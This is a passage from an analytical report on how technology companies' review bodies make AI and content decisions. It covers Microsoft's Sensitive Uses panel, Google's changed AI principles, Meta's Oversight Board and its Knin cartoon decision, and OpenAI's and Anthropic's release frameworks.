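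An older case shows how reviewers' conditions can leave the difficult question open. Smart Impression drafts the summary section of a radiology report. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the team left it off by default and made radiologists approve each draft before it enters the patient's record. By the end of the public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged. The drafts may have been good, or the radiologists may have been checking them less carefully. Microsoft's reviewers of health tools say they often focus on that kind of over-reliance.

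The report's account of release decisions does not say how many releases were refused, how many were approved with conditions, or how many cases reached the expert panel or the senior leaders. It mentions no votes or dissent. All the products in its case studies went ahead, as did the others from the same year listed in Microsoft's *Principles and approach*, including memory in the workplace version of Copilot, which had a Sensitive Use review. Under the rules for using other companies' AI, restricted uses "cannot proceed", but the report does not say how often this rule stopped a use.

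Refusals do occur. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft said in 2023 it had declined to build and deploy certain applications. A Microsoft witness also told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that reviewers consider whether a project can go forward at all. A simple count of refusals might miss some cases. For example, the agency that wanted face recognition at traffic stops withdrew after hearing Microsoft's objections, and someone compiling the count could reasonably record that as the customer's decision.

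Microsoft could publish a list of its sensitive uses, much as English research ethics committees do for studies. The list would give the type of use, the decision, the main conditions and the reason, but not the customer's name. The published process includes no way for the driver or the prisoner to appeal, and without such a list they would have little to base an appeal on.

### Why escalation lowers agreement

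Suppose Microsoft set up a second panel and gave both panels the same 1,000 cases. They might agree on 98 per cent of the 950 routine cases, which existing guidance mostly settles, but on 60 per cent of the 50 cases that staff escalated.

| Cases | Number | Panels agree on | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Escalated | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 961 | 96% |

A company could truthfully announce 96 per cent agreement between the two panels, even though someone affected by an escalated decision would face a 40 per cent chance that the other panel would have decided differently.

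The gap follows from how cases reach a panel. Staff escalate a case when the guidance doesn't settle it or when they can't agree among themselves, so the process removes the easy cases and collects the ones where the arguments are closely balanced. Suppose that each panel approves a given case with some fixed probability, independently of the other. If that probability is 99 per cent, the two panels agree on

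0.99² + 0.01² = 0.98

of such cases. If it is 72 per cent, they agree on

0.72² + 0.28² = 0.60

The panels in this example are equally careful with both kinds of case. They agree less on the escalated cases only because reasonable reviewers could more often decide them either way.

Overall agreement can rise while the panels agree less often on the hard cases. If better forms raised agreement on the routine cases to 100 per cent, and agreement on the escalated ones fell to 50 per cent, the rate at which two coin tosses match, the panels would agree on 950 + 25 = 975 of the 1,000 cases. Overall agreement would rise from 96 to 97.5 per cent.

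Looking only at the escalated cases can mislead in the other direction. Suppose 25 of the 50 concern voice cloning, with 70 per cent agreement, and 25 concern surveillance, with 50 per cent. The company then writes a clear rule on voice cloning, and those cases become routine. Agreement on the remaining escalated cases drops from 60 to 50 per cent, even though the company has become more consistent. To learn whether a panel is improving, a company would have to give it the same hard cases before and after the change, or at least report agreement on routine and escalated cases separately and say when the boundary between them moved.

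No technology company has published figures like these. The closest real evidence is the English trial involving premature babies, where committees seemed to agree well until they had to give a final answer on a hard question about consent.

### Lending, emotions, voices and faces

In 2021 Reuters interviewed the AI ethics chiefs of Google, Microsoft and IBM about previously unreported decisions. The article, which Claims Journal carried, lets readers compare how the three companies handled related technology, though they were not considering the same proposal.

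Google's clearest case began in September 2020, when a financial firm asked Google Cloud for AI to help decide who should get a loan. Google expected credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year, but its cloud ethics committee voted unanimously against the project. The committee, known internally as Lemonaid, had about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers. It reasoned that an AI system would have to learn from past lending and might repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other groups.

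Lemonaid had already rejected three similar proposals in the previous year, including ones from a credit card company and a business lender. The committee now turned these decisions into a policy of skipping every deal related to creditworthiness until someone resolved the concerns about bias. Google's sales staff had also wanted a broad ruling, presumably because they were tired of preparing bids that would fail. Such a policy treats banks consistently, but it also excludes a bank whose system would be fairer than its loan officers.

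Microsoft's rules on lending are different. Its training page lists the denial of financial services as an example of a sensitive use, so a lending project gets a review and might pass. In late 2020, Google could have rejected a bank's project and Microsoft could have approved the same project with conditions, even if both companies had followed their own procedures exactly. Google's later rules for generative AI are closer to Microsoft's approach. The December 2024 version prohibits automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as finance and housing if no human supervises them, which implies that customers may make such decisions under supervision.

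Google and Microsoft came close to agreeing on AI that reads emotions. In 2020, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, held back new services of this kind. It decided that inferring feelings from faces could be insensitive, partly because the link between expressions and feelings varies between cultures. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire similar features. BetaNews' *Microsoft to retire some facial recognition technology* quotes its explanation that scientists do not agree on what emotions are, that inferences do not carry over well between regions and groups of people, and that the technology raises privacy concerns. Fortune (2022) reports a similar statement from Sarah Bird, a manager in Microsoft's cloud AI unit.

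The two companies reached the same decision and shared at least one reason. Their decisions weren't independent, because Google's had been in the news for months and outside critics had been making the same points to everyone. Still, their agreement suggests that evidence can help committees agree when the dispute is partly about whether a product works. If a face doesn't reliably show what a person feels, there is less benefit to weigh against the intrusion.

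Google was less consistent in its own decisions. Since 2015 it had sold a tool that sorted photographs of people by joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. A second cloud committee, Iced Tea, blocked 13 more emotions, including embarrassment and contentment, while the original four stayed on sale under review. The argument about culture applies to sorrow as much as to embarrassment. The obvious difference is that customers were already using the older labels, so removing them would have been harder than blocking new ones. In 2021 Google said it might soon drop the service, but its documentation still listed the four ratings in 2024. That December, Google released PaliGemma 2, an image model that it said could describe emotions in a scene.

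Microsoft took much longer to decide on voice cloning software, which could imitate a person's voice from a short recording. The software could restore speech to people who had lost it, but it could also produce fake recordings of politicians. Natasha Crampton, who leads the company's responsible AI work, told Reuters that the Sensitive Uses panel debated it for more than two years and consulted Smith. Microsoft fully released the software in February 2021, with restrictions. Customers had to verify that the person whose voice they copied had consented, and a team with trained champions had to approve each purchase.

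The panel may have debated for so long because it was careful, because its members disagreed, or because it was waiting for the engineers to build the safeguards. Microsoft has not said which, and an applicant with a similar product would want to know. The company has kept the main restriction. According to its report on 2024, the voice service is among those open only to approved customers, who may not use it to impersonate political figures in ways that could mislead the public. When Microsoft added speech to its Copilot assistant that year, it also built a mechanism to block any output that differed too much from the available voices.

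Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt face recognition to detect fevers and masks. IBM's ethics board, made up of about 20 department heads, declined. Its co-chair, Christina Montgomery, said that staff could do the checks by hand with less intrusion on privacy, because nobody would keep photographs for an AI database.

Microsoft and IBM both turned down face recognition, but for different reasons. Microsoft's group thought the technology would make too many harmful mistakes in traffic stops, while IBM's board thought its client did not need it to check masks. A near-zero error rate would weaken Microsoft's objection but not IBM's, which would be weaker if no one were available to check masks by hand.

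IBM told Congress in June 2020 that it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition, and that it opposed using the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. In 2023 it won a British government contract worth about £55 million for a biometric platform that included face matching for police and immigration officials. IBM replied that the platform was not for mass surveillance and that it still did not sell a general-purpose product. Whether IBM kept its word depends on what counts as "general-purpose", a term the company chose itself.

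These stories all come from the people who ran the committees, and they mostly show the committees saying no. Rights activists told Reuters that companies should not make such decisions alone. Jascha Galaski, of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, said that truly independent and transparent company committees might be better than any other solution, but he did not think they were realistic.

### When a company changes its principles

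Google had tried to bring in outsiders two years earlier. In March 2019 it announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year to consider questions such as face recognition and fairness. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google closed the council before it met, so there are no decisions to compare with those of the internal committees, which continued with executives and staff as members.

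Those committees applied AI principles that Google had published in 2018, after employees protested against its work on analysing drone footage for the American military. In the principles, Google said it would not pursue weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, or technology whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. It also ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

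In February 2025 Google replaced the principles and dropped the list. The new text commits the company to projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, with human oversight and in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained the change in a blog post, saying that AI had become a general technology used by billions of people and that democracies should lead its development in a competitive world.

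Suppose a Google committee received a proposal in 2024 for an AI system to guide missiles, and receives an identical one today. The old principles required it to refuse, but under the new ones it may approve if it judges the benefits to national defence large enough. Approval would contradict the earlier decision, although each decision would be consistent with the company's stated principles at the time. The new principles would also permit the committee to follow its own precedent and refuse again, which would treat like cases alike.

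So a company can make almost any decision consistent with its principles by rewriting them first. Perry's comparison with a promise helps to show the harm in this. Someone who announces in advance that they will no longer keep a promise has not broken it in quite the same way as someone who ignores it, but the people who relied on it are no better off. Google's employees and customers could at least see the change and read the reasons for it. If a committee had instead quietly begun to interpret "weapons" more narrowly, they would have had no visible change to object to.

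Breaches of the new wording are also harder to prove. Under the old list, an outsider could check, at least in clear cases, whether a product was a weapon designed to injure people. To show that a product's risks outweigh its benefits, the outsider would need the company's estimates of both and an argument for how to weigh them. Two committees applying the new standard in good faith could disagree about a missile system that they would probably have agreed on under the old list. Measured agreement at Google could therefore fall even if committee members were just as competent and careful as before.

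Microsoft has kept its six AI principles but rewritten the detailed rules beneath them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes a new version of its standard, with core requirements that always apply and others for particular situations, such as agents or emotionally sensitive conversations, that the company can revise as the technology changes. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped write it. Frequent revision makes sense when products change this fast, but it makes past decisions harder to use as guidance. A champion who finds an approval from 2023 needs to know which rules the reviewers applied and whether they would approve the same thing now. If each record gave the version of the standard and the reason for the decision, a later reviewer could tell whether a different answer came from new facts, a new rule or a new set of reviewers.

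## Meta's Oversight Board and its published decisions

Microsoft and Google have told outsiders about a few of their committees' decisions. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, funds the Oversight Board, a committee that publishes its decisions and reasons in a public database. The board had issued more than 200 decisions by July 2026. Most concern a single post, which is very different from the release of an AI system, but no other technology company has a committee whose reasoning outsiders can follow from case to case.

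### From a disputed post to a decision

*From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's five-year review, traces the Board to 2018. Facebook was then being criticized over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and over hate speech during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar, and people inside the company accepted that executives should not make such consequential decisions about speech on their own. The Board picked its first cases in October 2020 and began issuing decisions in January 2021.

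Cases can come from the person who posted something, someone who reported it, or Meta. Under the Oversight Board's charter (2023), users must first exhaust Meta's own appeals, and the Board then looks for cases with the greatest potential to guide later ones. In 2021, users submitted more than a million cases. The Board shortlisted 130 and decided 20, or about one in 50,000 of those submitted. Because the Board seeks out difficult cases, its decisions are a poor guide to how often Meta gets posts wrong. In one early set of 27 decisions, it overturned Meta 20 times, but the rate in a random sample of posts would almost certainly have been much lower.

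A panel of five members, including at least one from the region concerned, considers each standard case. The panel aims for consensus but can decide by majority if it doesn't reach one. The published decision may include the minority's reasons, and the panel members' names can stay secret. The whole Board must approve the draft by majority before publication, and it can order a new panel to review the case again.

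That last step matters for consistency. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) puts the membership at 20. Suppose 12 members would remove a certain post and eight would leave it up. If staff drew the panel at random, the eight would have a majority on it with probability

(56 × 66 + 70 × 12 + 56) / 15,504 = 0.30

There are 15,504 possible panels, and the top line counts those with three, four or five of the eight members. Two panels drawn this way would agree only 58 per cent of the time. A vote of all 20 members should correct most of these chance results, provided the 15 who were not on the panel read the draft critically instead of simply trusting the colleagues who studied the file.

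The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes three types of binding decision. Everything else the Board issues is advice.

| What the Board issues | What Meta must do |
|---|---|
| Standard decision: a full review of one or more posts | Carry it out, unless that could break the law |
| Summary decision: an analysis of a case in which Meta has since changed its mind | Carry it out, unless that could break the law |
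| Expedited decision: a rapid review when the consequences are urgent | Carry it out, unless that could break the law |
| Recommendation attached to a decision | Consider it and respond publicly |
| Policy advisory opinion, given at Meta's request | Consider it and respond publicly |

The Board therefore makes the final decision on whether a particular cartoon stays on Facebook, while Meta keeps final control over the rule applied to later cartoons.

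### The human-rights test and a cartoon about rats

The Board asks whether Meta's treatment of a post fits the company's content rules, its stated values, and its human-rights responsibilities. It assesses the human-rights responsibilities with a test borrowed from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds states. Meta committed in 2021 to respect human rights under a voluntary United Nations framework for businesses.

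A restriction on speech must pass all three parts of the test. Legality requires a public rule that is clear enough for people to know what it forbids and doesn't give enforcers unlimited discretion. The restriction must also have a legitimate aim, such as protecting other people's rights. Finally, it must be necessary and proportionate, which means that it can achieve its aim, that no less intrusive measure would do so, and that its burden on speech is in proportion to the interest it protects.

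The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* (2022) shows the test in use. In December 2021, a Croatian Facebook page posted an edited Disney cartoon of the Pied Piper, with the town renamed Knin. Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state during the war of the 1990s. Croatian forces retook it in 1995, and some Serbs fled on tractors. In the cartoon, rats who want a "pure rat country" take over the town until a piper leads them into a tractor and they disappear forever. The video never names Serbs. It drew more than 380,000 views, and 397 users reported it.

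About 40 Croatian-speaking moderators reviewed the post, and all of them found it acceptable. Meta had told its moderators to apply the letter of the policy and not to consider intent, partly to make enforcement consistent. They took the rule against comparing people to animals to cover only explicit comparisons. Meta and the Board both later concluded that all the moderators had been wrong. The case is an unusually clear example of Friesen's "decision-maker's dilemma", because the instruction that made the moderators agree also kept them from considering what the tractor meant.

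Meta changed its position twice after the Board selected the case. It first removed the cartoon, saying that the cartoon broke the spirit of its hate speech policy but not the letter. Then, while drafting its explanation for the Board, it decided that the cartoon had broken the letter too.

On legality, the Oversight Board found that the policy covered implied comparisons, but that the wording and the guidance to moderators were not clear enough. It asked Meta to clarify both but upheld the removal. If 40 trained reviewers who spoke the language could not tell that the rule covered the cartoon, the person who posted it may not have known either, and a strict reading of the legality requirement would have protected the post.

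The aim was easy to establish, since hate speech rules protect other people's right to equality. Most of the argument was about necessity. The Board used the Rabat Plan of Action, United Nations guidance on incitement to hatred whose factors include context, intent, form and reach. The region had recently been at war, attacks on Serbs in Croatia were increasing, and the page had more than 50,000 followers. The Board conceded that the video would not cause imminent harm, which the Rabat Plan requires before a state may restrict speech as incitement. But it held that a company may be stricter than a state, because deleting a post is milder than prosecuting its author.

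It then had to rule out gentler measures. It said that labels and warning screens would not adequately protect against the cumulative effect of such posts. The decision cites an earlier case for this but no evidence about how labels affect the people who see them. A critic could reasonably ask for that evidence. It matters for accountability that the critic can see which claim to challenge, whereas readers of Microsoft's decisions on prison face recognition cannot tell whether anyone considered the prisoners' consent.

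The test makes a panel answer the same questions each time, which should improve agreement on reasons, but it leaves the final weighing to judgment. Meta describes free expression, or "Voice", as its paramount value, and the Board decided that "Dignity" and "Safety" outweighed it in this case. Another panel of five could follow the same steps and conclude that a cartoon unlikely to cause imminent harm should have stayed up behind a warning.

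### How the Board uses its earlier decisions

Under the Oversight Board's charter, earlier decisions are "highly persuasive" when the facts, the applicable policies or other factors are substantially similar. This is close to Perry's view of precedent. A panel may depart from an earlier decision, and the charter does not require it to explain why.

Precedent has worked best on a procedural question. In one of the first cases, Instagram had removed a breast cancer awareness post because it showed a nipple. Meta restored the post after the Board took the case, then argued that there was no longer any disagreement to settle. The Board replied that the disagreement only had to exist when the user ran out of appeals. Otherwise Meta could have avoided review of any awkward case by reversing its decision in time. In a later decision about a different removed post, the Board applied the same rule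 in one sentence, citing the earlier case by number. The rule also let the Board continue with the Knin case after Meta had taken the cartoon down.

Precedents about values are harder to apply. For the point about labels, the Knin panel relied on a case about Zwarte Piet, a Dutch festive character traditionally played in blackface. In that case, a majority of the Board held that the cumulative harm of hate speech could justify removing a post even if the post did not directly incite violence or discrimination. The Knin decision extended that reasoning to a group that the video never named, and it records no dissent. The Board had begun to rely on a once-contested view in decisions that apparently did not divide it. American review boards build up local precedents in a similar way but do not publish them, whereas readers can look up the Zwarte Piet decision and see that the Board was split.

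The Knin decision also seems inconsistent with an earlier decision that it does not discuss. In the earlier case, a user had quoted Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, apparently to comment on American politics, and Facebook removed the post under its policy on dangerous organisations. The Board found the policy too unclear to meet the legality requirement and restored the post. The wording was unclear in both cases, yet the cartoon in the Knin case stayed down. One fairly good distinction is that the cartoon celebrated the expulsion of an ethnic group, whereas the quotation praised nobody. If the Knin panel had drawn this distinction, later users would know that an unclear rule can still be enforced against them if their post is harmful enough.

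The Board has drawn a clearer line in cases about threats. In its five-year review, it describes restoring several political posts whose violent language was figurative, including an Iranian protest slogan that literally translates as "death to Khamenei" but that protesters used to mean "down with Khamenei". It is stricter about credible threats, especially from people in power, and cites a case about Cambodia's prime minister. Moderators can use these cases to assess a new threat by asking whether anyone could carry it out and who is threatening whom.

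Meta decides whether moderators ever ask these questions. It has committed to consider extending a decision to "identical content with parallel context" if that is technically and operationally feasible, but it decides what is identical and what is feasible. Hardly any two posts are identical if examined closely enough. As of 2022, Meta could also use a decision to remove matching posts that were still on the site, but not to restore posts it had already taken down, even though the Board was founded to protect expression.

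Reform could start with letting the Board decide when its precedents apply, defining the two conditions properly, and applying earlier decisions to appeals that are still open. A more ambitious scheme would randomly recruit ordinary users in each region to judge whether an earlier decision covers a new appeal, and let the Board correct their mistakes. If five users each spent ten minutes on every one of a million appeals a year, the work would take about 830,000 hours, or some 460 full-time jobs, which Meta could afford. But hundreds of small panels would have to decide what counts as "similar", and they would probably disagree, much as research ethics committees disagree about minimal risk.

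### Evidence that the Board treats speakers differently

The largest count of the Board's decisions comes from a critic who used to work on Meta's content policy team and supported the Board when it began. His working paper for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, covers more than 100 cases. Among the decisions that set general norms, about 60 per cent expanded expression and 40 per cent restricted it, and the restrictive ones tended to be more forceful and far-reaching. He also classified posts by their politics and found that the Board allowed 90 per cent of left-coded speech to stay online, compared with 41 per cent of right-coded speech.

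A gap of 49 points is large, and anyone who thinks the Board neutral ought to explain it. Bias is one explanation. Another is that the two groups contained different kinds of post. Suppose the Board applied a single rule to everyone and allowed 95 per cent of posts that criticise governments and 30 per cent of posts that attack ethnic or religious groups. If criticism of governments made up 92 per cent of the left-coded cases and 17 per cent of the right-coded ones, the Board would allow

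0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.90

of the left-coded posts and

0.17 × 0.95 + 0.83 × 0.30 = 0.41

of the right-coded ones. Those proportions are invented to fit, and the true mix may be nothing like them. Even if it were, the Cato author could answer that a rule so much harder on one kind of speech is exactly what he objects to. But that would be a complaint about the rule and not about inconsistent application of it.

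To separate the two, someone would have to give panels matched posts that differ only in their target, such as the Knin cartoon with the Serbs and Croats exchanged. The Board's ordinary work can't supply this evidence, because a single panel normally decides each case. Its archive shows whether decisions fit together over time, but not how often a second panel would have disagreed with the first. Outsiders know more about such disagreement among English research ethics committees, which publish far less than the Board but have been tested for it.

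### What Meta does with the advice

The Board's recommendations could affect many more people than its verdicts. In its review, the Board says Meta has implemented 75 per cent of more than 300 recommendations. Two Board members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), are more careful in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They say that, by the Board's own count, Meta has implemented roughly 75 per cent "either whole or in part".

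Partly implementing a recommendation can fall well short of implementing it in full. After a case about a post that accused Tigrayan forces and civilians of atrocities in Ethiopia, the Board made three recommendations. Meta carried out part of the one about its definition of safety and took no further action on another about unverified rumours. On the third, which called for an independent study of Meta's role in the conflict, it agreed only to assess feasibility. A count of recommendations adopted at least in part would show one success out of three, though the study might later add a second. It would also give a sentence about safety the same weight as a full investigation.

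Meta's own accounts use a different measure, the number of recommendations the company has responded to. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, gives this number as 326 by 31 December 2025. A response can be a refusal, so the figure does not show how many recommendations Meta adopted. Turner also reports that after the Board asked for more specific notices about posts that governments had reported as illegal, the share of users who received a notice rose over a year by 9 per cent on Facebook and 16 per cent on Instagram.

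The Board has also tried to measure effects on speech. After Meta changed how it treated the Iranian slogan, Instagram posts containing it rose by 29 per cent across the same pages, groups and accounts. The daily number of widely viewed posts containing the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", rose by 19.5 per cent after Meta began removing fewer posts with the word. One would expect such increases, but Iranians were protesting at the time and would probably have used the slogan more anyway. Without data on comparable words that Meta treated as before, one can only guess how much of the increase the Board caused.

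A better-documented change came from Board advice that Meta was free to ignore. Since early 2025, users who commit a first minor violation have been able to avoid a strike, a penalty mark that can lead to account restrictions, by completing a short exercise on the rules. In three months, nearly three million people on Facebook and Instagram started the exercise, and more than 80 per cent of them finished it.

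### Accountability to users, and dependence on Meta

Of the conditions that make up accountability for reasonableness, the Board best meets publicity. The Knin decision sets out the facts, Meta's arguments, the rules, the earlier cases and the reasons for the result, at far greater length than any hospital committee has. But the Board does not publish its reasons for declining the other cases, which numbered more than a million in 2021 alone.

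The Board's reasons also mostly satisfy the relevance condition, because users, governments and advertisers with very different politics could accept that clarity, harm and less intrusive measures matter. Participation is more limited. The Board invites public comments, but it received only two about a cartoon with 380,000 views. Nobody from the page that posted the cartoon offered a defence of it.

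Users whom Meta has turned down can appeal to the Board, which is unusually independent, but those who lose there have no further appeal. Only Board members can ask for a second panel, and they do so before the decision is public, so nobody outside can point out a mistake in time. Meta never told the 397 people who had reported the cartoon that it had eventually agreed with them, and the Board recommended that it notify people in such cases in future.

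Critics press hardest on enforcement. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* describes the Board as existing at the whim of its creator and issuing decisions that resemble court rulings but technically bind no one. The Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, counter in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* that Meta has kept its promise to uphold the Board's decisions and has responded publicly to its recommendations, even when it did not like them. Helfer and Land (2023), in *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, think the comparison with domestic courts is misplaced. They liken the Board to international human rights tribunals, which also lack a police force and rely on the governments they judge to comply. This comparison is fair, though a government that defies a tribunal usually breaks a treaty, while Meta would only be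 breaking its word or a contract.

The Board also depends on Meta for money, though this dependence is subtler. Meta pays into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back funds because it dislikes a decision, and the trustees, whom Meta appoints, may not remove a member over one. Meta committed $130 million at the start and another $150 million in July 2022. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza announced a further sum that secures the Board's work through 2028. These arrangements protect members from punishment for past decisions, but they give less protection against the pressure of knowing that Meta must choose again whether to fund the Board in 2029.

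The Board also depends on Meta for facts. Meta supplies the information that is "reasonably required", and the Board concedes in its own review that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like.

The Board is also slow and small. The Knin decision came out on 17 June 2022, about six months after the post. Members can answer that the Board picks cases for their wider lessons and was never meant to be a complaints desk, and that urgent cases can go through expedited review. This is a good answer only if Meta applies the lessons. The Board's remit is growing. According to its news page, it has begun to decide cases about whole accounts, and it upheld a ban in the first one.

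The most serious test came in January 2025, when Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The Board later criticised the company for making the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, but could not block them because its binding power covers posts, not policies. The Board's earlier decisions are also persuasive mainly while the policies behind them stay much the same. When Meta rewrites its hate speech rules, part of the Board's case law immediately becomes obsolete, as Google's old commitments did when it adopted new AI principles.

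The human-rights part of the test is more durable, because Meta cannot amend a treaty. A panel could still find that a post the new rules allow does enough harm to justify removal, or that the new rules are too vague. Meta has also gone back to the Board on at least one part of the change. Turner reports that the Board agreed to advise on extending Community Notes, in which users add context to one another's posts, to other countries. This advice could arrive before the decision rather than two years after it, though Meta would not have to follow it.

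Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* says that, after five years, few are satisfied with the result. That is probably right, and the dissatisfaction depends partly on what people expected. The Board is a weak check on Meta's power to set its own rules, but it is by far the technology industry's best source of reasons that outsiders can read, compare and criticize.

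### From posts to AI systems

In 2026 several of the Board's members proposed that AI companies adopt similar oversight. Yoshino and Lemos argue that oversight needs independent and representative overseers, standards that the company can't change for its own convenience, and openness about decisions and how the company responds. Their minimum requirements include irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, members from around the world, published reasons, and a clear line between binding decisions and advice. The company must respond publicly to both. They credit Anthropic for its public benefit structure but criticise its oversight trust as opaque and endorse a complaint that nothing enforces its constitution for the model Claude.

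Others wrote about AI oversight in the autumn. Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) draws on her experience as a Board member to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) is an open letter of 1 October to the people building AI. An article in Just Security proposes such boards as one layer of oversight, alongside civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and user councils.

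Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, from July 2026, reports that no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the Board. Meta may also be an obstacle. *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* points out that Meta has always controlled how much influence the Board has, and may not want people who know its internal processes to advise its competitors. The members have an interest in having the Board work with other companies, since new clients would bring it money and standing.

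A trust, fixed terms and a rule against dismissing members over their decisions would protect the independence of a committee judging AI systems much as they protect the Oversight Board's. The company's duty to respond in public would also transfer with little change.

A decision about an AI system would be much harder for outsiders to assess than a decision about a post. A post is short, finished and public, so a reader of the Knin decision can form a view of the cartoon. An AI system can produce an unlimited number of answers, and the company usually holds the most important evidence about it. The Board has begun to address this problem by prompting ten models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Meta, to study how they treat political speech. Outsiders can test released models this way, but they can't check an unreleased model or find out what the developer's own tests showed.

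An AI board would also have to decide before release, when the company has the most money at stake in quick approval. Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post in seconds, and a six-month wait mainly harms the people involved in the dispute. A board that ruled on an AI release six months later might be judging a product the company had already replaced. If the company had let people download the model, no ruling could get it back.

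The Oversight Board reviews a tiny fraction of disputed posts, but an AI company makes few enough major releases that a board could review all of them. Nobody could then accuse the board of choosing convenient cases. However, it would have far fewer precedents, and each would become outdated quickly. A ruling that last year's model was safe to release does not show that a more capable model is safe, although it might still help to know which tests the board relied on, what level of risk it accepted, and what would have changed its mind.

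The proportionality test could carry over to the imagined hospital chatbot, though applying it would be complicated. Legality would require the hospital to tell patients plainly when the software might contact a relative. Preventing suicide is a legitimate aim. To show necessity, the product team would need evidence that alerts save lives and that a less intrusive design, such as alerting a contact the patient has chosen, would not save nearly as many. The committee would then have to decide whether reaching ten patients in danger justifies exposing the other ninety.

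That sequence puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict privacy. A committee could instead begin with the patients' right to life and require the privacy officer to justify withholding the alerts. The starting point might not matter when the evidence is good, but the evidence available before a launch is thin, so whichever side has to prove its case will often lose. Two committees could therefore apply the same test to the same file and reach opposite verdicts. Speech cases mostly avoid this problem because Article 19 establishes which right comes first. An AI board would need to specify the starting point in its charter, or at least state in each decision which side had to prove what.

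The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, offers an alternative to a board by calling on all leading AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. The evaluators would examine systems, serious incidents and the companies' safeguards, keep editorial control of their findings, and take no payment that depends on the results. They would have access that the Oversight Board lacks, but the letter's conditions cover assessment and publication and don't include a power to stop a release. The two models could be combined, with evaluators establishing what a system does and a board deciding whether that is acceptable.

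The Forum also wants each company to use several evaluation organisations and to encourage them to share how their conclusions differ. A board could do the same by giving some releases to two panels and publishing both sets of reasons. The Oversight Board has enough members to try this now with a few posts a year.

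## Release decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic

Most of the rulings that Meta's Oversight Board publishes concern posts that are already online, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have to make their decisions about an AI model before the public can use it. Both companies have published their procedures. Executives normally make the final decision, while other bodies advise them, receive their reports or can intervene.

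### Who assesses, advises and decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tests its models for dangerous abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Staff send separate reports on the test results and the planned safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from different departments. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others.

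The group only advises. The CEO or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair and can decide without them, so the group can't delay a release by refusing to finish its review. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a recommendation may not reflect the majority's view. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* points out that the framework does not identify the members.

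OpenAI's board can reverse the CEO's decisions or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, but the framework does not require either body to approve each release. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee, and Obsolete reports that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, is no longer a member. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's centre for AI standards.

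Anthropic's executives get more help from staff and less from committees than OpenAI's do. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Its experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues and usually some outsiders criticise it. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. They report their decision to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors.

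| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses the model | Staff | Staff |
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers, usually some outside experts |
| Decides | CEO or a person the CEO designates | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Can intervene | Board's Safety and Security Committee may review the decision, and the board may reverse it | Board and Trust must approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing |

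Anthropic's directors could presumably overrule the CEO in other cases too, as a company's board usually can, but the policy provides no regular occasion for it.

Leaving the decision to one or two people avoids the discursive dilemma, in which a committee's majority views contradict one another. It also makes precedent less necessary while the same people stay in their jobs. But the public cannot tell whether a different executive with the same reports would have released the model.

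### What a threshold can settle

Both companies set capability thresholds and call for stronger safeguards when a model crosses them. OpenAI's upper threshold is "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets.

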